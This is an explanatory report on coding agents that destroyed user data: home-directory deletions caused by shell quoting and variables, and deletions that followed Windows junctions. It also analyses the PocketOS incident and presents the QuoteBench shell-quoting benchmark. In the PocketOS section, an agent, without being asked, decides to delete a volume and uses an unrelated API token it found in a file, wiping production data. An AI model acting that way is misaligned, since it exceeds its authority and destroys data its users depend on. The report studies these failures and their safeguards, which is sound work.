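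If this is right, the agent knew that its target was the real home directory, whereas in Codex's case `$HOME` had a value the agent didn't expect. In Guillemot's case, the false belief was about the agent's own script. A variable collision may explain why the script's check failed, but Guillemot published no code that would settle this. The test's design was a worse mistake, because any fault in the script would destroy the files it was meant to protect. A throwaway folder outside `/tmp/` would have tested the same rule. Guillemot recovered much of his work from GitHub and from fragments elsewhere on the disk, which he had Codex piece together.

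### A warning that bash executed

A third home directory was deleted on 4 August 2026, in a case involving both quoting and variables. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) retells a bug report from a Windows user who had asked Codex to inspect the logs of earlier sessions. Codex built a command that told bash to run a log file, in effect `bash rollout.jsonl`, instead of reading it as data.

The first record in the log contained OpenAI's instructions to the model, including a warning never to run `rm -rf $HOME`. The command in the warning was in backticks, which mark code in Markdown. Bash runs any text in backticks as a command and inserts the output, even inside double quotes, so the quotation marks around the log text gave no protection. Bash expanded `$HOME` correctly and deleted the directory. The command also discarded its error output, so the failure was silent. Vaughan cites only the bug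 report, but each step is ordinary bash behaviour.

### Junctions

The agent in Guillemot's case wrote its delete script because of a concern that a link in `/tmp/` might lead a deletion to files elsewhere. A month later, that happened to another developer on Windows.

A junction is a Windows folder entry that points to another folder. It looks like an ordinary directory, so if `mirror\data` is a junction, a program that opens it may be working on files in `project\data`. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a case in which a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a mirror of a project. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions. The new script left the junctions in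 place but followed them and deleted files in the folders they pointed to.

The deletion took 103 seconds, and the script's log counted 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project. The script had already finished when the agent wrote to him, in Antipov's translation, "Craig, stop and read. I broke something". The deletion also damaged the `.git` folder with the project's local history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server.

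All of this comes from the developer, whose Reddit post is now gone, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale, though the numbers are consistent with each other. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same mechanism, but its source is TechRadar, so it isn't independent confirmation.

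None of the three reports shows the script or names its language. It matters which delete operation it used, because they treat links differently:

| Operation | Effect on the folder behind the link |
|---|---|
| `rmdir /s` on a folder that contains a junction | None, only the junction goes |
| `del` with a junction's name | Deletes the files directly inside it |
| Python's `shutil.rmtree`, version 3.8 or later | None, only the junction goes |
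| Python's `shutil.rmtree`, before version 3.8 | Deletes the contents, then the junction |
| A Python loop with `os.walk` and `os.remove` | Deletes the files, leaves the junction |
| `rm -rf link` on Linux | None, only the link goes |
| `rm -rf link/*` on Linux | Deletes the contents, except hidden files |

The loop would reproduce the reported pattern, in which the junctions survived but the files behind them were deleted. Even a careful programmer could easily make this mistake. `os.walk`, which lists everything below a folder, doesn't follow symbolic links unless told to, but it doesn't count a Windows junction as a symbolic link. Whatever the agent wrote, plain `rmdir /s /q`, the command behind the lost drives, would probably have done no harm here if given the correct path.

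### Permissions

Sottiaux said the `$HOME` deletions happened in full access mode, without a sandbox or auto review, a feature that checks and rejects risky actions. Shumer acknowledged that he had used full access. According to OpenAI's documentation, the `Auto` preset lets Codex edit files and run commands in the working directory, but Codex must ask before it edits anything outside. Those limits should normally have prevented the deletion of a home directory, but not a deletion inside the workspace.

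Some users turn the protection off because it interferes with their work. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes the loss of about 240 GB by a user who had switched on full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. Vaughan believes that the log file bypassed Codex's sandbox because bash ran it directly. This is doubtful, since a sandbox that restricts bash normally also restricts whatever bash starts, and he doesn't report which mode the user had chosen.

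Cursor requires the user's approval for terminal commands by default, but a setting called Auto-Run removes that step. The employee who answered the Composer report advised requiring approval again and adding `rmdir /s /q` and similar commands to a list of forbidden commands. Another Cursor user who had lost a C: drive received the same advice and objected in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* that having to fear a wiped drive whenever an agent clones a repository defeats the purpose. The Antigravity user first blamed automatic execution in the default configuration. After others replied that Antigravity requires approval before it runs commands, he wrote that a long run of harmless requests conditions people to click "approve".

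Approval can also fail when the user isn't fatigued. The Cursor command gives the right folder's full path between what look like matching quotation marks, so a user who read it carefully would probably have approved it unless they knew PowerShell's escaping rules. The forbidden list would have worked better because it matches `rmdir /s /q` whatever the path.

In the junction case, Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not support Windows without WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. A separate backup would have helped more than a sandbox, which might not have saved the files. The live project was probably in the area where the agent had permission to work, in which case a sandbox would have allowed the deletions.

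### Mistakes that people make too

In *rm rf home*, a developer called barish describes writing a backup script with the path `"~/backups"` in quotation marks. Bash replaces `~` with the home directory only when it is unquoted, so the script created a folder literally named `~`. When he saw the folder, he typed `rm -rf ~` without thinking and deleted his home directory. `rm -rf ./~` would have removed only the folder. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a user reported in December 2025 that Claude's command-line agent had also deleted an entire home directory after being asked to clean up an old repository.

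People make the PowerShell mistake too. Notebookcheck called the backslash in the February script a typo that could have happened to anyone. That is a little generous, since the script was wrong in a systematic way, but people who move between bash and Windows do write `\"` out of habit. Human programmers have also made the mistake of following junctions, as Python's standard delete function did until version 3.8.

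A skilled person seems less likely to test an unproven delete script on their own home directory, or to pass a log file to bash when asked to read it. People also tend to press Ctrl-C when a cleanup that should take a moment keeps running. The Codex command that should have removed one small folder ran for 14 seconds until a timeout ended it, and by then it had deleted almost everything in the workspace.

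## PocketOS and Railway's volume deletion API, April 2026

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The agent sent one well-formed request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, and Railway's servers carried it out.

The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted a little over a day after the incident. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. It ran into a credential mismatch while working in staging, a separate environment for testing changes before customers see them. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a disk that holds a service's data. To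 do this, it needed an API token, a secret string that shows a request is authorized. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains.

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

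### A volume ID and no environment

The agent used curl, a program that sends web requests, and gave it the token and this instruction:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

Railway's API uses the query language GraphQL, in which a mutation is a request that changes data. The volume deletion mutation identifies a volume by its ID and does not specify an environment, so nothing in it limits the deletion to staging. The request would have passed a check of field names and types because the ID was valid.

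In the source code of Railway's command-line tool, version 5.6.1, the requests that attach a volume to a service or detach it include both a volume ID and an environment ID, but the delete request includes only the volume ID. An agent that generalised from attaching to deleting would expect a deletion to affect only one environment.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether environments shared the volume ID. This explanation fits two different mistakes. Railway's API reference page, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. If PocketOS's volume had instances in both staging and production, the agent misunderstood the API and expected the call to remove only the staging instance, when it removed both. If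 the volume existed only in production, the agent had picked the wrong volume, and understanding `volumeDelete` correctly would not have helped.

The remark about a shared ID suggests that the agent misunderstood the API, but neither Crane nor Railway has published a list of the volume's instances. The remark is also weak evidence, like the agent's confession in the Gemini CLI case. Futurism noted that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis. The request itself is better documented, since both Crane and Railway published it.

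Railway's command-line tool would have caught one of the two mistakes. It looks for the volume in the environment the user has selected and stops with an error if the volume isn't there. With staging selected, it would have stopped if the volume existed only in production. If the volume had instances in both environments, the tool would have found it and sent the same request as the agent did, which didn't specify an environment.

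It is also unclear which API call would have removed only the staging instance. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon inspected the API's schema in August 2026 and found no `volumeInstanceDelete`. An environment field would not have guaranteed that the deletion affected only staging. The call that creates a volume has such a field, but Railway's staff merged a fix that made it deploy an instance to every environment again, as Railway does with services, according to *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a support thread started by mattijsdp.

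### Reversible in the dashboard, final in the API

Until August 2025, deleting a volume on Railway was always permanent. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) then announced a 48-hour grace period during which customers could restore a deleted volume with one click. The grace period covered only deletions made through the dashboard, Railway's web interface, but the announcement did not mention the API, so a reader could easily assume it covered every deletion.

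| Period | Deleting in the dashboard | Calling `volumeDelete` |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | Final at once | Final at once |
| August 2025 to late April 2026 | Restorable for 48 hours | Final at once |
| Since late April 2026 | Restorable for 48 hours | Restorable for 48 hours |

Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an engineering post from before the PocketOS incident, explains how the grace period works. The dashboard collects a user's edits as a staged change for one environment. When the user applies a change that deletes something, the server checks that the user is an administrator and has completed two-factor authentication, if it is enabled. It then marks the volume for deletion, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours. But the function that starts this process deletes immediately if the delay flag is off, or if the request lacks a user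 or the ID of a staged change. The post doesn't show the code behind `volumeDelete`, but a direct API call involves no staged change, so it would presumably have led to immediate deletion.

Before PocketOS lost its data, Railway's support staff knew that the API and the dashboard deleted volumes differently. On 13 April, a customer's Postgres database wouldn't start because two volumes were mounted at the same path. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes using `volumeDelete` to resolve the conflict and deleting the wrong volume, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API call deletes permanently and without a grace period, that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, and that this was in the API documentation. Eleven days later, when Crane reported his loss, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

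It is less clear whether the PocketOS agent falsely believed the deletion could be undone. In its explanation, the agent called the deletion irreversible and never said it had counted on an undo. If it thought the volume held only staging data, it may not have cared whether the deletion was permanent. The immediate deletion made the agent's mistake about scope far more damaging, but probably didn't cause it.

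### Crane's diagnosis and Railway's

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. He complains that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, yet the agent broke its written rules. One rule the agent quoted is narrower than he suggests, since it forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, and a request to Railway is not a git command. The agent did break another rule it quoted, which was never to guess. Crane doesn't say whether anybody approved the curl command or whether Auto-Run, the setting that skips Cursor's approval step, was on.

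He makes three main criticisms of Railway. A single request could delete production data with no confirmation. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted the backups. And a token that PocketOS had created for managing domains could also delete databases, which the page for creating tokens didn't mention.

Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the request was authenticated and that the API treated it like any other request from a deployment script. He attributes the loss to the token, which had access to everything in the account, and to the agent, whose interpretation of its task drifted until deleting a volume looked like a reasonable step. He concedes that the process for creating tokens steered people towards granting too much access.

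Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether tokens can be limited. Crane writes that no token can be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace, a project and a single environment. Crane seems to be wrong about environments, but his main complaint still holds, because PocketOS needed a token for domains and Abdelwahab describes none apart from a separate scheme for third-party apps. If the domains belonged to production, a token limited to the production environment could probably still have deleted the production volume. A token limited to staging would have been safe, but might have been useless for the job.

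Some customers blamed Crane. In sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one wrote that others should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Crane answers that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

Railway's case is weakest where it contrasts people with agents. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes a human who "hesitates before a bad command" and an agent that just calls the next tool. Yet antjanlaban, who writes in the first person and mentions no agent, had made much the same mistake with the same call less than two weeks before. However, deciding unprompted to delete something and searching for a token do look more like an agent's behaviour.

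### Whether reading the documentation would have been enough

The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. The API page has this sentence under the delete call: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The sentence makes clear that deletion is permanent, but the page has no warning there about which environments are affected, and permanently deleting a staging volume may be reasonable. A careful reader could infer the scope from the definition of a volume instance higher on the page, since the delete call refers to a volume and not to an instance. A separate page, Railway's *Backups*, lists among its caveats that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

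The agent could also have read Railway's general documentation on volumes, which described the 48-hour window. That window did not apply to the API at the time, but an agent that found this page first would reasonably have concluded that it could undo the deletion.

Querying the volume before deleting it would have helped the agent more than reading documentation about volumes. The API page also describes read-only calls that list a project's volumes and give the details of an instance. One such query should have shown which environments the volume belonged to, whichever of the two mistakes the agent was making.

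Another Railway customer, serendipity-sws, asked before deleting anything. In *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, the customer had a live Postgres database in production and an unused copy in staging, and wanted to remove only the copy. Railway had two ways to delete a service, and the difference would be hard to guess from their labels. The option in the service's own settings deletes it only from the environment on the screen, whereas the one under "Manage Services" in the project settings deletes it from every environment.

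### Recovery and what Railway changed

Railway recovered PocketOS's data, as Crane wrote in a 27 April message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. So Crane's post, written before the recovery, overstates the permanent loss. The customer antjanlaban had asked for "even a block-level snapshot", but the employee who answered on 13 April did not mention any disaster backups.

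Railway changed `volumeDelete` so that a deleted volume can be restored for 48 hours, and it now delays deleting the backups too. Abdelwahab writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward". The change does prevent instant loss, but an administrator still has to notice the deletion in time to restore the volume. The scope of the call has not changed. In August 2026 customers were still calling `volumeDelete` with only a volume ID, so an agent that confuses staging with production can still take a company's database offline until somebody restores it.

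He also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which gives them a fixed set of tools without storing a token on disk. He claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true only if the agent has no other way to call Railway's API. The PocketOS agent had a shell, curl and a token from an unrelated file, and it would still have had all three if it had been given the MCP server.

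Railway's command-line tool has its own safeguards, but they are uneven. It prompts for confirmation before deleting a volume. When no person is at the terminal, it stops and displays a suggestion to add `--yes`, which most agents would presumably do. If the account uses two-factor authentication, the tool also requires a code, which is a better barrier because an agent normally can't produce one. According to Railway's reference page for the tool, the command that deletes a single file in a volume is blocked for AI agents. The page lists no such restriction on deleting a whole volume.

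### Deletions that looked like failures

The new grace period soon misled people into thinking that accepted deletions had failed. In August 2026, meirelon moved a Postgres database to another region and deleted the old service, which left a volume that was not attached to any service. The dashboard didn't display the volume, so meirelon deleted it from the command line. The tool reported `Volume "<name>" deleted` and the API returned `true`, but the volume was still in the list. Next, meirelon attached it to a new service and deleted it again, then tried deleting the new service instead. The resulting bug report said that every method reported success but none removed the volume.

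Railway explained in an automated reply that the deletion had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour window. meirelon accepted this at once and suggested that a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have ended the investigation at the first attempt instead of the fifth.

After the Gemini CLI incident, Gupta recommended checking the result of every write. meirelon checked after every attempt, with both the command-line tool and a direct query. But the check also depended on the belief that a deleted volume disappears from the list. During the grace period, a volume's status can remain "Ready", and version 5.6.1 of the tool shows the planned deletion on a separate line, "Deletes on". In the direct query, meirelon requested the status and the attached service, but not the deletion date.

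This was not the only such case. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) lists six attempts to delete a volume that Railway had already scheduled for removal, then asks staff to delete it on the server without touching the live database in the same project. Repeating the request did no damage, since each attempt named the same volume by its ID. Escalation is more worrying, because an agent convinced that a narrow deletion has failed might well try a broader one, and here the next broader target was the project, which contained production data.

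Railway's API page, in a copy from August 2026, still describes the deletion as permanent and doesn't mention the 48-hour grace period. An agent that believes this will be more careful before it deletes something, but after a mistaken deletion it will have no reason to try to recover the data. The grace period also caused a problem for one customer on the free plan, who reported in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that a deleted volume still counted towards the resource limit, so the service could not be deployed again.

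Even people who know about the grace period can fail to restore a volume. In July 2026, a customer who had accidentally deleted a development database saw the "Deletes on" line and tried to recover the volume by attaching it to a service. According to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), the tool reported success, but the files remained inaccessible. After the customer had lost the data, Railway explained that a volume in its grace period is effectively frozen, and that the correct way to restore it is through a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators.

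## QuoteBench: what a second parser does to correct commands

Railway's servers received the PocketOS agent's request exactly as the agent wrote it, but a shell command can change before it runs. In the Windows deletions, PowerShell and `cmd.exe` between them turned the path of one folder into the root of a drive. QuoteBench, an experiment published by Li, Zhang, Tresp and Yang in August 2026, measures how often such changes break commands that were correct when the model wrote them, though it covers only bash. Of 415 commands that worked when bash ran them directly, 292 failed when an extra shell parsed them first.

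### The tasks

QuoteBench has 56 small tasks in 14 families, such as writing a file, committing to Git, replacing text with `sed` and renaming files in bulk. The model answers each task with a single bash command and gets no second attempt. A test program runs the command in a fresh copy of a prepared directory and compares the result with the required final state, so a command that exits with zero but leaves a wrong byte in a file fails. To test this scoring, the researchers damaged correct results in 197 ways, and the scoring program rejected every damaged result.

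The researchers built the families around real mistakes by agents, drawing on 86 incidents from their own sessions with Codex and Claude and 17 more from public bug reports. Fourteen of the tasks are ordinary controls. The other 42 contain text or file names with apostrophes, dollar signs, backticks or spaces, which are likely to cause trouble. A model's score therefore doesn't indicate how often the model makes such mistakes in everyday work, where most commands are less awkward.

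### One task by hand

Here is an invented task in the same style. The file `notes.txt` should contain this line:

```
Use `pwd`, not "cwd".
```

Backticks and double quotes both have special meanings in bash. The usual solution is to put the text in single quotes, which make everything between them literal:

```
printf '%s\n' 'Use `pwd`, not "cwd".' > notes.txt
```

`printf` prints the text and a line break, and `>` sends the output to the file. If bash runs this command directly, the file is correct. Now suppose that the harness pastes the command between double quotes and hands it to a second bash:

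```
bash -c "printf '%s\n' 'Use `pwd`, not "cwd".' > notes.txt"
```

The first shell parses the whole line before the second one starts. The single quotes are now inside double quotes, where they are ordinary characters and protect nothing. According to GNU's *3.1.2.3 Double Quotes*, a page of the bash manual, dollar signs and backticks keep their special meaning there. So the first shell runs `pwd`, which prints the current directory, and inserts the output. The double quote before `cwd` ends the string and the one after it begins another, so both disappear. The `\n` survives, because a backslash between double quotes has an effect only before a few characters, and `n` isn't one of them. If the current directory is `/home/ana/app`, the second shell receives this:

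```
printf '%s\n' 'Use /home/ana/app, not cwd.' > notes.txt
```

This command is valid, but it writes the wrong line and exits with zero, so the failure is silent. If the text had been "the cwd" instead of "cwd", the command would have failed with an error. The space would have been outside the quotation marks, so the first shell would have split the command there, and the second shell would have stopped at an unclosed single quote.

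A model that knows about the extra shell can add backslashes:

```
printf '%s\n' 'Use \`pwd\`, not \"cwd\".' > notes.txt
```

The first shell removes them and passes on the original command. But if bash runs this version directly, the single quotes keep the backslashes, and they end up in the file. The right answer for one path is wrong for the other. There is a command that works on both, because `printf` can produce characters from their octal codes, but few people would think of writing it:

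```
printf 'Use \140pwd\140, not \042cwd\042.\n' > notes.txt
```

### Two instructions and two paths

QuoteBench separates the path a model believes its command takes to bash from the path it actually takes. Each model answered every task twice, under instructions that differed in one sentence. One version said that bash would receive the reply verbatim. The other said that the harness would paste the reply, R, between double quotes to make `bash -c "R"`. Neither version explained how to quote the command for that path. QuoteBench then ran every stored reply both ways, without calling the model again, so any difference between two runs of the same reply comes from the path.

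These are the results for GPT-5.6-sol, one of OpenAI's models:

| What the model was told | Run directly | Run inside `bash -c "R"` |
|---|---|---|
| The reply runs directly | 94.6% (53 of 56) | 30.4% (17 of 56) |
| The reply goes inside double quotes | 55.4% (31 of 56) | 91.1% (51 of 56) |

An ordinary evaluation would tell the model the truth about its path each time and compare 53 tasks with 51. It would conclude that the extra shell hardly matters. But that difference of two tasks is the sum of two large effects:

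51 − 53 = (17 − 53) + (51 − 17) = −36 + 34

In percentage points, the extra shell costs 64.3, and the model wins back 60.7 by writing different commands once it knows.

The 36 lost commands were right for the path that the model assumed. That assumption was false, but it came from the instructions, so it would be unfair to count these failures against the model's knowledge of bash. The 55.4% in the table reflects the reverse mismatch, where the model escaped its text for a shell that wasn't there.

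GPT-5.6-sol also seems to work from the description it receives rather than from a memorised fix for double quotes. In a further test, the researchers told it that the harness would use single quotes instead. Its replies passed 53 of 56 tasks inside single quotes but only 10 inside double quotes.

### Differences between models

The researchers ran the full comparison on eight models, each with fixed settings:

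| Model | Run directly | Same replies, extra shell | New replies, model told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 28.6% | 89.3% |
| Opus-5 | 96.4% | 30.4% | 89.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 98.2% | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | 58.9% |
| Opus-4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |

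Every model lost between 55.4 and 73.2 points when its commands went through the extra shell. Being good at bash gave almost no protection. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score on the direct path but did slightly worse than Qwen with the extra shell. The awkward text caused only part of the loss. On the 14 control tasks alone, the models lost 28.6 to 57.1 points, because they use double quotes and dollar signs in routine commands too.

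The models differ in the last column. Six recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points when the instructions mentioned the extra shell. Qwen recovered nothing, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite failed three more tasks than before. The added sentence seems to have had little effect on how those two wrote commands, since their new replies still did about as well on the direct path as their earlier ones. Gemini-3.5-Flash's direct score is the most misleading. It beat GPT-5.6-sol by one task on the direct path but trailed it by 18 when the instructions mentioned the extra shell.

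More reasoning helped substantially only when the instructions described the path. Raising Opus-4.8's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score with the extra shell from 39.3% to 94.6% when it had that description, but only from 28.6% to 30.4% when it didn't. At their best settings, GPT-5.5, Opus-5 and Fable-5 each solved all 56 tasks when given the description.

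The researchers also tried adding explicit advice on escaping. Sonnet-4.6, a mid-range model, went from 32 tasks to 46, the two weak models gained one task each, and GPT-5.6-sol dropped from 54 to 49. It may therefore be worth testing such advice on the model in question before relying on it in an agent's instructions.

Some operations stayed difficult even for models that knew about the second parser. On average, they recovered about half the loss when writing JSON (a text format for structured data) or replacing text with `sed`. They recovered much less when handling hostile file names, and did worse than before with file patterns for `find`. This is probably because the dangerous characters are visible in a JSON task, whereas in a `find` command the model has to notice that its own pattern or variable will reach another shell first.

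Because models might have learned some of the published tasks in training, the researchers wrote 42 new ones with troublesome text and kept them private. GPT-5.6-sol passed 92.9% directly, 19.0% with the extra shell, and 97.6% after being told about the extra shell. Opus-4.8 had the same direct score but recovered only to 42.9% after being told. The extra shell therefore causes failures beyond the published tasks.

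### ssh, `docker exec` and CI

The wrapper in the experiment is artificial, but second parsers are common. The best-known example is ssh, the standard program for running commands on another machine. If a command has several arguments, ssh joins them with spaces and sends the result to the server, according to OpenBSD's manual. The server then gives that one string to a shell. In *SSH quoting*, the Debian developer Colin Watson works through this example:

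`ssh user@machine.local bash -lc "cd /tmp;pwd"`

The command prints the directory where the session started, not `/tmp` as it appears it should. The local shell removes the quotation marks, ssh joins the pieces, and the server receives `bash -lc cd /tmp;pwd`. The remote shell parses this as two commands. The directory change happens in a separate bash that exits at once, so it doesn't affect `pwd`. If an agent wrote `rm -rf *` in place of `pwd`, the command would empty the remote home directory (apart from hidden files) instead of `/tmp`.

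The same thing happens to file names. In a message to an OpenSSH mailing list, Watson pointed out that `ssh host cat 'path with spaces'` arrives as four words, so `cat` looks for three files. Putting the whole remote command in an outer pair of quotes solves both problems. Watson writes that he wouldn't have designed ssh this way, but that so much software uses ssh as a transport that changing this behavior now would be enormously disruptive.

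The researchers checked whether their wrapper was a fair stand-in by rerunning the stored replies through a real ssh connection, as `ssh localhost "R"`. Seven of the eight models lost exactly as many points as with the wrapper, and Gemini-3.1-Pro lost one task fewer. This strongly supports the mechanism, though connecting a machine to itself doesn't test what else can go wrong on a remote server.

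`docker exec`, which runs a command inside a container (an isolated environment with its own files), doesn't parse its arguments a second time. But it also can't run a chain of commands such as `echo a && echo b` by itself. Docker's documentation recommends `sh -c "echo a && echo b"` for that, and this adds the second parser. The double quotes are harmless in that example. They matter in this one:

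`docker exec my_container sh -c "rm -rf $HOME/cache"`

The shell on the developer's machine replaces `$HOME` before Docker starts. If the value is `/home/ana`, `rm -rf` runs on `/home/ana/cache` inside the container. That path probably doesn't exist there, so the command deletes nothing and still exits with zero. With single quotes, the container's own shell would replace `$HOME`.

In continuous integration (CI), where a server builds and tests each proposed change, the extra step is often a template. GitHub's *script injections* explains that its system replaces expressions inside `${{ }}` with their values before the shell reads the script. The page's example puts the title of a pull request, a proposed change to the code, between double quotes. GitHub is concerned about attackers, but developers often put code in backticks when they write titles, and an innocent one would be enough:

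```
title="Document `make clean`"
```

Bash would run `make clean` on the server and use its output as part of the title.

An agent that writes an ssh command itself can see that a second shell will parse it, so its situation is closer to that of the models that knew. The experiment's largest losses apply when the second parser is hidden in somebody else's wrapper. The researchers read the source code of six agent systems. Codex passes the command to a shell as one argument, Microsoft's AutoGen writes generated code to a temporary file, and OpenHands splits the command into an argument vector and starts the program without a shell. As the researchers describe them, none of the six pastes a reply unescaped between double quotes. Developers who write a wrapper that does so, for example to send an agent's commands to a remote machine, risk a loss of 55 to 73 points, but those figures are not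 a forecast for the six existing systems.

Moving commands between operating systems did much less harm. In an earlier run, the models wrote commands for macOS, and the researchers ran them on Linux, where many standard tools behave differently. Scores moved by at most 8.9 points, and for some models they went up.

### Exit codes and ShellCheck

Another part of the study, without the extra shell, shows how far an agent can trust an exit code. Six models wrote commands both as plain text and through their vendors' tool-calling interfaces. The researchers ran every command with both the macOS and the Linux versions of the standard tools. Each of the four combinations had 4,368 runs, of which 116 to 222 failed.

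Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failures returned exit code zero. These silent failures made up only around 1% of all runs, on tasks that the researchers had picked for their difficulty, but an agent that treats zero as proof of success would miss them all. Failures that return an error matter less, because a real agent would see a syntax error and could try again, while QuoteBench allows only one attempt.

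ShellCheck, which looks for common mistakes in shell scripts without running them, didn't help much either, flagging only 34.6% of the failures caused by nesting. The `notes.txt` example shows the difficulty, since the model's reply contains no mistake. The rule documented in ShellCheck's *SC2016* warns about backticks inside single quotes, in case the author wanted bash to run them. ShellCheck might well flag the reply under this rule, but the suggested fix is to use double quotes, which would make bash run `pwd` even on the direct path.

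ShellCheck can find more problems in the full line, which includes the wrapper around the reply. Its rule *SC2140* covers a bare word between two quoted strings, which is what `cwd` becomes. But a harness would have to check the line it is about to run, not the reply it received. ShellCheck's *SC2029* catches `ssh host "echo $HOSTNAME"`, which prints the name of the local machine, and *SC2087* covers the same mistake in a multi-line script sent to a server. Both rules depend on the word `ssh`, which is missing from the agent's text if the harness adds the connection later.

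### Escaping at the boundary

When the caller controls the wrapper, the problem has a complete solution. The harness can escape the reply as it pastes it in. ShellCheck's *SC3050* gives a method that works in any standard Unix shell, which is to replace every single quote with `'\''` and put single quotes around the result. For the `notes.txt` command, that produces something ugly but correct:

```
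bash -c 'printf '\''%s\n'\'' '\''Use `pwd`, not "cwd".'\'' > notes.txt'
```

Bash's `printf %q` and Python's `shlex.quote` can escape a command automatically, so that the second shell receives exactly what the model wrote.

Escaping all 448 stored replies, 56 from each of the eight models, gave every one the same outcome as on the direct path. All 292 broken commands worked again, and the 33 that had failed directly still failed because they were wrong. Saving each reply as a temporary script and running the file gave identical results. Repairing commands in the harness is therefore more dependable than relying on the model to do it. The strongest models recovered the whole loss at some settings, but the two weakest recovered none of it.

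Developers can also use a temporary script when someone else controls the wrapper, as with a remote server or a CI system, but someone then has to copy the file over and delete it afterwards. If that isn't possible, developers can tell the model what path its commands take, which works for the stronger models.

Replacing shell commands with structured calls removes one layer of quoting but usually adds another, because most tool calls are sent as JSON, which also treats double quotes and backslashes as special characters. Six models lost 51.8 to 66.1 points when the researchers pasted their replies into JSON without escaping them, but lost no points when a JSON library handled the escaping.

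In a small pilot, two models described the operation they wanted in named fields instead of writing a shell command. They succeeded in 25 of 36 attempts, compared with 35 of 36 in bash. Ten of the eleven failures left the wrong final state, mostly because the instructions put markers around the text and the model copied the markers along with it.

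## What command and tool-calling benchmarks say about how often agents err

QuoteBench's tasks are deliberately awkward, so its results don't show how often a coding agent gets an ordinary command wrong. Other benchmarks use more typical work, but some count wrong commands, others count failed tasks, and none counts users who lost files. These figures can differ more than a hundredfold for the same agent.

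### One error rate, several denominators

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its commands wrong, and an error in one command doesn't change the odds of an error in the next. Each command is right with probability 0.98, so 50 commands in a row are all right with probability 0.98^50, or about 0.364. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 63.6%

If the tool reports an error, the agent can often fix it, so the silent errors matter more. In *QuoteBench*, 23.4% to 47.0% of failing runs exited with zero. If a quarter of the errors here are silent, 0.5% of all commands fail without a message, and the same formula gives the last column:

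| Commands in the session | At least one error | At least one silent error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 22.2% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 63.3% |

Even an agent that repaired every loud error would still have the silent error rates in the last column.

Real errors are not independent, though. An agent that thinks it is on Linux when it is on a Mac will get `sed -i` wrong every time it uses it. If sessions are 50 commands long, an agent that gets 2% of its commands wrong could have errors in only 2% of its sessions, with every command in them wrong, or in all of its sessions, with one error in each.

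The share of users who lose files differs from both the per-command and per-session error rates. If a thousand developers each run 20 sessions of 50 commands, the rates above give 20,000 errors in a million commands, 5,000 of them silent. If one silent error in a thousand destroys something important, about five developers lose files. With these invented numbers and independent errors, the agent gets 2% of commands wrong, makes at least one error in 64% of sessions, and destroys files for 0.5% of users.

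These error rates don't measure how often agents fail whole tasks. An agent can get five flags wrong, correct each one and finish the task, or it can run 50 correct commands that solve the wrong problem.

### One request, one command

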